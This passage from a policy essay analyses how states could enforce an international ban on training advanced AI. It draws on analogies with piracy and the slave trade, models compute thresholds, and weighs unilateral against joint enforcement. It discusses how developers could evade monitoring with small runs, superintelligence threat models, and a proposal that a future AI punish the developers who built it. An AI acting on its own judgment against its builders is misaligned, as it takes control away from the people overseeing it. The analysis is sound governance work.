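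*Reason* also objects that the American bill would punish developers for what their systems could do, not for any harm they had caused. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, and the bill forbids both abilities. If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. A broad definition does more harm when foreign governments enforce it. An American developer who thought the law had been wrongly applied to his work could argue his case before an American judge, but under Article XII another country could act against his data centre before any court had heard him.

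## Whether the lessons of piracy and slave trading carry over to AI

MIRI's treaty draft would let any member act against a forbidden AI project on its own judgment, much as any navy may act against pirates. States have seldom quarrelled over the power to punish pirates, for reasons particular to pirates. Few of those reasons apply to AI development, which has more in common with the slave trade, so the record on piracy is weak evidence that states could safely extend the power to AI.

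### AI development and piracy

Pirates were private robbers whom no government would defend. The companies that train the largest AI models are also private, but they pay taxes at home, sell to their governments and can expect help from them in a dispute abroad. This makes them more like privateers, who raided for profit under a government licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments will be involved in the major AI projects and that the main cheats to worry about are well-resourced states. A group that hid its work from its own government would be more like a pirate crew. But if that government supported the ban, it would want to stop the group and would have the police to do it, so other states would seldom need to step in.

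Pirates also worked on the high seas, which have no government and where the states with jurisdiction had few police. A data centre stands on some state's land and usually draws power from its grid. If that state wants to enforce a ban, it can send inspectors to the building. If it doesn't, foreign forces can reach the building only by entering or attacking its territory. Developers can also spread one training run over several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to become easier. If a run were spread over three countries, three governments would have jurisdiction.

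The law defines piracy narrowly, and a captain can usually tell whether one ship has attacked another. Nobody has an equally clear test for dangerous AI. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic that the measure ignores the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve problems.

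*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives an example from Kaplan's comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on a capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A limit on training operations is similarly precise but indirect. The alternative, forbidding AI that could overpower humanity, describes the danger better but leaves foreign prosecutors plenty of room to interpret the offence broadly.

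AI differs most from piracy in who profits. By the nineteenth century no major government gained from piracy, while the United States and China both expect great wealth and military strength from AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* judges an American slowdown largely by how much of its lead over China the United States would lose. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) thinks any agreement would be vulnerable to defection, because a state could gain a tremendous advantage by secretly building a superintelligence that served human values.

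Supporters of a ban reply that this advantage is an illusion. According to *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, so a leader who understood this would no more build it than start a nuclear war. If every leader believed that, no state would expect to profit, and AI would fit the piracy model much better. Enforcement would be easy because hardly anyone would try to break the ban. But a ban needs strong enforcement when some governments are unconvinced, and those governments would protect their developers.

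### AI development and the slave trade

The slave trade was a lawful business when Britain began its campaign, and training large AI models is lawful now. Marshall's reasoning in *The Antelope* would therefore apply. A state that wants to stop the training can prohibit its own companies from doing it, but it can take away another state's right to continue only with that state's consent.

Slave traders looked for a flag that would protect them, and AI developers could likewise rent computers in a country that had not joined the ban. How much this matters depends on whether developers in other countries can advance without the leading country's work. When Britain left the slave trade in 1807, slavers elsewhere already had the ships and skills to replace it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they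 could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy. A country that acts first might therefore lose less to its rivals than Britain did, at least while it is still ahead.

The treaties against the slave trade are also a useful model for when to enforce a prohibition, since their equipment clauses let courts condemn a slave ship with no captives aboard just for carrying shackles. Limits on clusters of AI chips likewise let inspectors act before anyone has built the forbidden system. But few honest merchants needed hundreds of shackles, while the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software or forecast the weather, so inspectors who act on equipment alone would make more mistakes with AI.

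Britain had the strongest navy, and many foreigners suspected it of selfish motives for using that navy against the slave trade. The United States could play a similar part in enforcing an AI ban, and it would meet the same suspicion, because a ban on new models would preserve American companies' lead. Britain could answer that it had given up its own slave trade, the largest in the world, before it policed anyone else's. The United States has not stopped its own companies. Britain also coerced Portugal and Brazil, which were too weak to fight. It could not coerce France or the United States, and nobody could safely coerce China, which has nuclear weapons.

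The slave trade is therefore the better guide to how governments would behave, and it suggests that an AI ban would face years of evasion. Neither case is a good guide to how much evasion the ban could survive. Slave-trade patrols did good in proportion to the number of captives they freed, even when that was only one in fourteen. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, stopping most projects achieves little in the end, because a single success would kill everyone. As an invented example, if enforcers had a 90% chance of stopping each serious attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts got through would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

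Nuclear weapons show the same difference. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) writes that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever had it, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up. Vermeer counts this as a success for controls on nuclear technology, and most people would agree. But if ten states had superintelligence, a ban on it would have failed completely.

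### Why trials may come too late

A court can punish a pirate after the robbery, and the trial may deter other pirates. If superintelligence kills everyone, no court will be left to try its developers. If it instead makes them rich and powerful, no court may be able to punish them. A developer who expects either outcome has little reason to fear a life sentence.

Trials are more useful against the earlier steps. Training a model above the limit or hiding a cluster of chips can be a crime in itself, and a state can try the people responsible while the harm is still only a risk. But a criminal case takes months and would not stop their colleagues from continuing elsewhere. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before developers finish training them, because after that a government would also have to control every computer that could run a copy. The power to seize equipment therefore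 matters more here than the power to punish. If a state protects the project, only the power to use force may be left.

Manheim suggests an unusual way to make the prospect of later punishment deter violations. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI deserves to lose more than he gained. A future superintelligence would learn of this, probably from its training data, and might refuse to reward the violators who built it. This would cost almost nothing and would not require a navy. But it depends on the AI caring about such agreements, and the main argument for a ban is that developers do not know how to make an AI care about anything in particular. Manheim accepts that an AI might not care and replies that building one would then be even more foolish, but that will not deter a builder who has misjudged his own AI.

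### When every state is affected

If only affected states could enforce a prohibition, most states would be excluded from most cases of piracy, since a pirate who robs a Danish ship has not injured Peru. Under the same rule, every state could enforce an AI prohibition if, as Scher and colleagues argue, anyone who built superintelligence would threaten everyone.

Lawyers faced a milder form of this problem long before AI. States may try foreigners who threaten their security from abroad, and Kontorovich warns that under a loose notion of harm this power could eventually become universal jurisdiction. He cites American courts that let the United States try foreigners for carrying drugs on the high seas, on the ground that the drug trade threatens national security. Drug trafficking is not subject to universal jurisdiction, but a broad enough idea of security gives a court much the same power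 over it.

Who judges the threat remains in dispute. The injury from piracy is usually plain, since the shipowner knows he has been robbed. The injury from superintelligence lies in the future, and experts disagree about how likely it is. A government that believes MIRI would regard a forbidden training run as an attack on its people, and might bomb another country's data centre to stop it. If the other government doesn't believe MIRI, it would regard the bombing as the attack, and both could sincerely claim self-defence.

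A treaty can reduce this disagreement by splitting the question in two. Inspectors with access to the records can establish whether a training run passed a fixed limit, and they need no theory of superintelligence to do so. Whether the run is dangerous enough to justify force is a judgment on which the acting state may be biased or wrong. MIRI's draft initially leaves both questions to that state. A treaty could instead require inspectors to report a finding on the first question before any member acts on the second, but a government could then delay the finding by refusing to admit them.

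### States that never agreed

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to draw nearly all other countries into an agreement by using their influence and offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. They think a deal between those two alone would gain only a couple of years before the next developer caught up, so any holdouts would matter.

One of the two lawful ways to bind a state that refuses to join a ban is through custom. If almost all states obeyed the ban for long enough and came to regard it as law, it would also bind states that hadn't joined. But this usually takes years, and a state that objects persistently while the custom is forming is generally exempt, so a government that planned to build superintelligence would know to object early.

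The other way is a binding decision of the UN Security Council, which could order every member of the United Nations to prohibit large training runs and could authorise force against one that refused. A permanent member could veto the decision, but the plan that Scher and colleagues propose works only if the United States and China both support it, which would leave only Britain, France and Russia to persuade. That would be hard, but a ban would need their support anyway, and the decision would bind countries that never signed. Without it, the countries that did sign would be in roughly Britain's position towards Brazil in 1845, with a reason to act but no clear right to do so.

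### How small a project inspectors would have to find

British patrols looked for ships with hundreds of people in the hold, whereas inspectors under MIRI's proposal would look for computers, and better training methods keep reducing the number of computers a developer needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that today takes 10²⁴ operations, the proposed limit, would take 3.7 × 10²² in three years.

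*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. The paper combines the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models, then fits the equation C = k log F + b, where C is the score, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra operations help, and b measures the quality of the methods. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A year of better methods therefore raised the score as much as multiplying the operations by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

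If training efficiency improved 6-fold each year, a run of about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations would match one at today's limit after three years. That is below the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²², so a developer could match what the treaty forbids today in a run that would not be subject to monitoring.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Equivalent of today's 10²⁴ limit after three years | Time until it drops below 10²² |
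|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 years |

The last row uses the low end of a range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the first stage of training.

The draft allows 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Running at half their rated speed, they would need about four years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, and few cheats would wait that long. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could get the same result in about 54 days. With a 6-fold yearly improvement, they would need about a week.

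These rates are uncertain. The estimates in Ho and colleagues' study range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which family of models supplies k. The rate may depend on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new method saves only a tenth at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many methods are like that, the table exaggerates what a small hidden run could do. The rate may also change over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so better methods may account for only part of that.

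IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in AI capability came from better methods and not only from extra computing. He said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is still up to a hundred times the proposed limit, so it does not show that anyone could build superintelligence below the limit. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses. Outsiders will probably misjudge a project that a government is hiding even more than they misjudge a company that sells its models openly.

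A treaty could lower its limits every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including personal ones. MIRI's draft is meant to avoid this by restricting research into better methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do such research, which makes it possible to keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers. Tracking researchers is still harder than counting chips. Vermeer found that successful controls on technology have mostly focused on physical things, because knowledge is much harder for governments to control.

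Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. They warn that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring, since a state could spread a forbidden run over many of them. Inspectors could immediately start visiting known sites and counting chips, but most other methods need years of development. Until those methods are ready, governments would often have to base their decisions on suspicion.

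### One suspicion and ten states

A simple model with invented figures shows how the choice of enforcer affects those decisions. Ten states learn that a country may be running a forbidden project. Each state decides independently, with a 30% chance of finding the evidence convincing and acting on it if the suspicion is true, and a 2% chance of acting by mistake if it is false.

If only one state is responsible, the chance of action is 30% for a real violation and 2% for a false alarm. If any of the ten states may act alone, the chance of action is one minus the chance that all ten hold back, which is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, for a real violation and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, for a false alarm. If at least three must agree, the chance of action is one minus the chance that none, one or two are convinced, which is 62% for a real violation and about 0.1% for a false alarm.

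To compare these arrangements, one has to weigh the two kinds of mistake:

expected loss = p × M × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × W × F

Here p is the chance that the suspicion is true, M is the harm from missing a real violation, and W is the harm from a wrongful attack. H is the chance of action on a real violation, and F is the chance of action on a false alarm. In the table, p is 10% and M is 100.

| Who may act | Acts on a real violation | Acts on a false alarm | Expected loss if a wrongful attack costs 10 | Expected loss if it costs 100 |
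|---|---|---|---|---|
| One responsible state | 30% | 2% | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Any state alone | 97% | 18% | 1.9 | 16.7 |
| Three states that agree | 62% | 0.1% | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Letting any state act goes from the best of the three arrangements to the worst as the harm from a wrongful attack increases. Once that harm reaches about 22, a little over a fifth of the harm from a missed violation, letting any state act is no better than requiring three states to agree. The chance that the suspicion is true matters as much. If it is 1% instead of 10%, letting any state act is the worst of the three even when the harm from a wrongful attack is only 10.

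The 18% in the table illustrates what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whichever member is most convinced, and that is often the one who has made the biggest mistake. Each state has only a 2% chance of error, but the chance that at least one of ten acts wrongly is almost one in five. In this example, about 63% of the attacks would hit a country that had done nothing forbidden, because false suspicions are nine times as common as true ones. If three states had to agree, that share would be about 1%.

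The opposite problem is the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants the job done but each would prefer someone else to do it. Suppose a state loses 30 by acting, and every state loses 100 if no one stops the violation. A lone state would act. With ten states, each is tempted to wait for the others. If all behave alike, the outcome is stable when each expects to lose as much by waiting as by acting, which requires a 30% chance that the other nine all wait. Each state then has a 12.5% chance of acting, and the chance that at least one acts is about 74%. With two states it would be 91%, so adding states makes action less likely.

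In the main example, suppose that sharing the duty cuts each state's chance of acting on a real violation from 30% to 3%. The chance that at least one state acts then falls from 97% to 26%, which is lower than the 30% chance with one responsible state. If false alarms fall in the same proportion, the expected loss is 7.6 when a wrongful attack counts as a loss of 10, and 9.2 when it counts as a loss of 100. Both expected losses are slightly higher than with one responsible state.

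Whether states enforce a prohibition too little or too much depends on what they gain from enforcing it. Trying a foreign pirate costs money and mostly benefits other states, so states wait for someone else to do it, as the shortage of piracy trials suggests. Bombing a rival's data centre could weaken the rival as well as enforce the prohibition, so a state might act on weak evidence. Allowing every state both to try violators and to attack data centres could therefore lead to too few trials and too many attacks.

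Assuming that states decide independently makes a requirement for agreement look more effective than it is. American and British services both relied on unreliable sources about Iraq, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. If one false suspicion in a hundred rested on a forgery that fooled everyone, the chance that three states would wrongly agree would rise from about 0.1% to 1.1%. If all ten states always reached the same conclusion, requiring three to agree would have the same effect as requiring only one to be convinced.

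### The argument over letting any state act

Supporters of letting any state act can answer that the example understates the stakes. If a missed violation means human extinction, it is far more than ten times as bad as destroying the wrong data centre, and a 38% chance of doing nothing about a real project is intolerable. Requiring agreement also lets the violator's allies stall. And the example treats the number of violations as fixed, although the threat of force is meant to reduce it. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that if powers such as the United States, China and Russia made clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed with them would probably not risk it.

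The argument from deterrence is the best of these, but a strong threat reduces the number of real violations without reducing the number of false suspicions. A larger share of the remaining suspicions is then false, so a larger share of the attacks is wrongful. In the example, if only 1% of suspicions were true, about 95% of the attacks would be wrongful.

Opponents also dispute how much harm a mistaken attack would do. Bombing a data centre in a small country might do 10 units of harm on the example's scale. Bombing one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, which might do close to 100 or more. Over twenty false suspicions, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 98% if any state may act alone, and under 2% if three must agree. Supporters can reply that no state would lightly attack a nuclear power, but then the threat would be weakest against the countries most able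 to build superintelligence.

The opponents' most useful proposal is to improve the evidence before loosening the rule. If shared inspections raised each state's chance of acting on a real violation from 30% to 50%, three states would agree on a real one about 95% of the time, nearly as often as at least one state would act alone on the poorer evidence. False alarms would stay at about 0.1%, and the expected loss would be about 0.6 whether the harm from a wrongful attack were set at 10 or 100. States that rely on the same inspectors can make the same errors, so the actual gain would be smaller. There would be no gain for a project that inspectors could not find, or for one in a country that refused to let them in.
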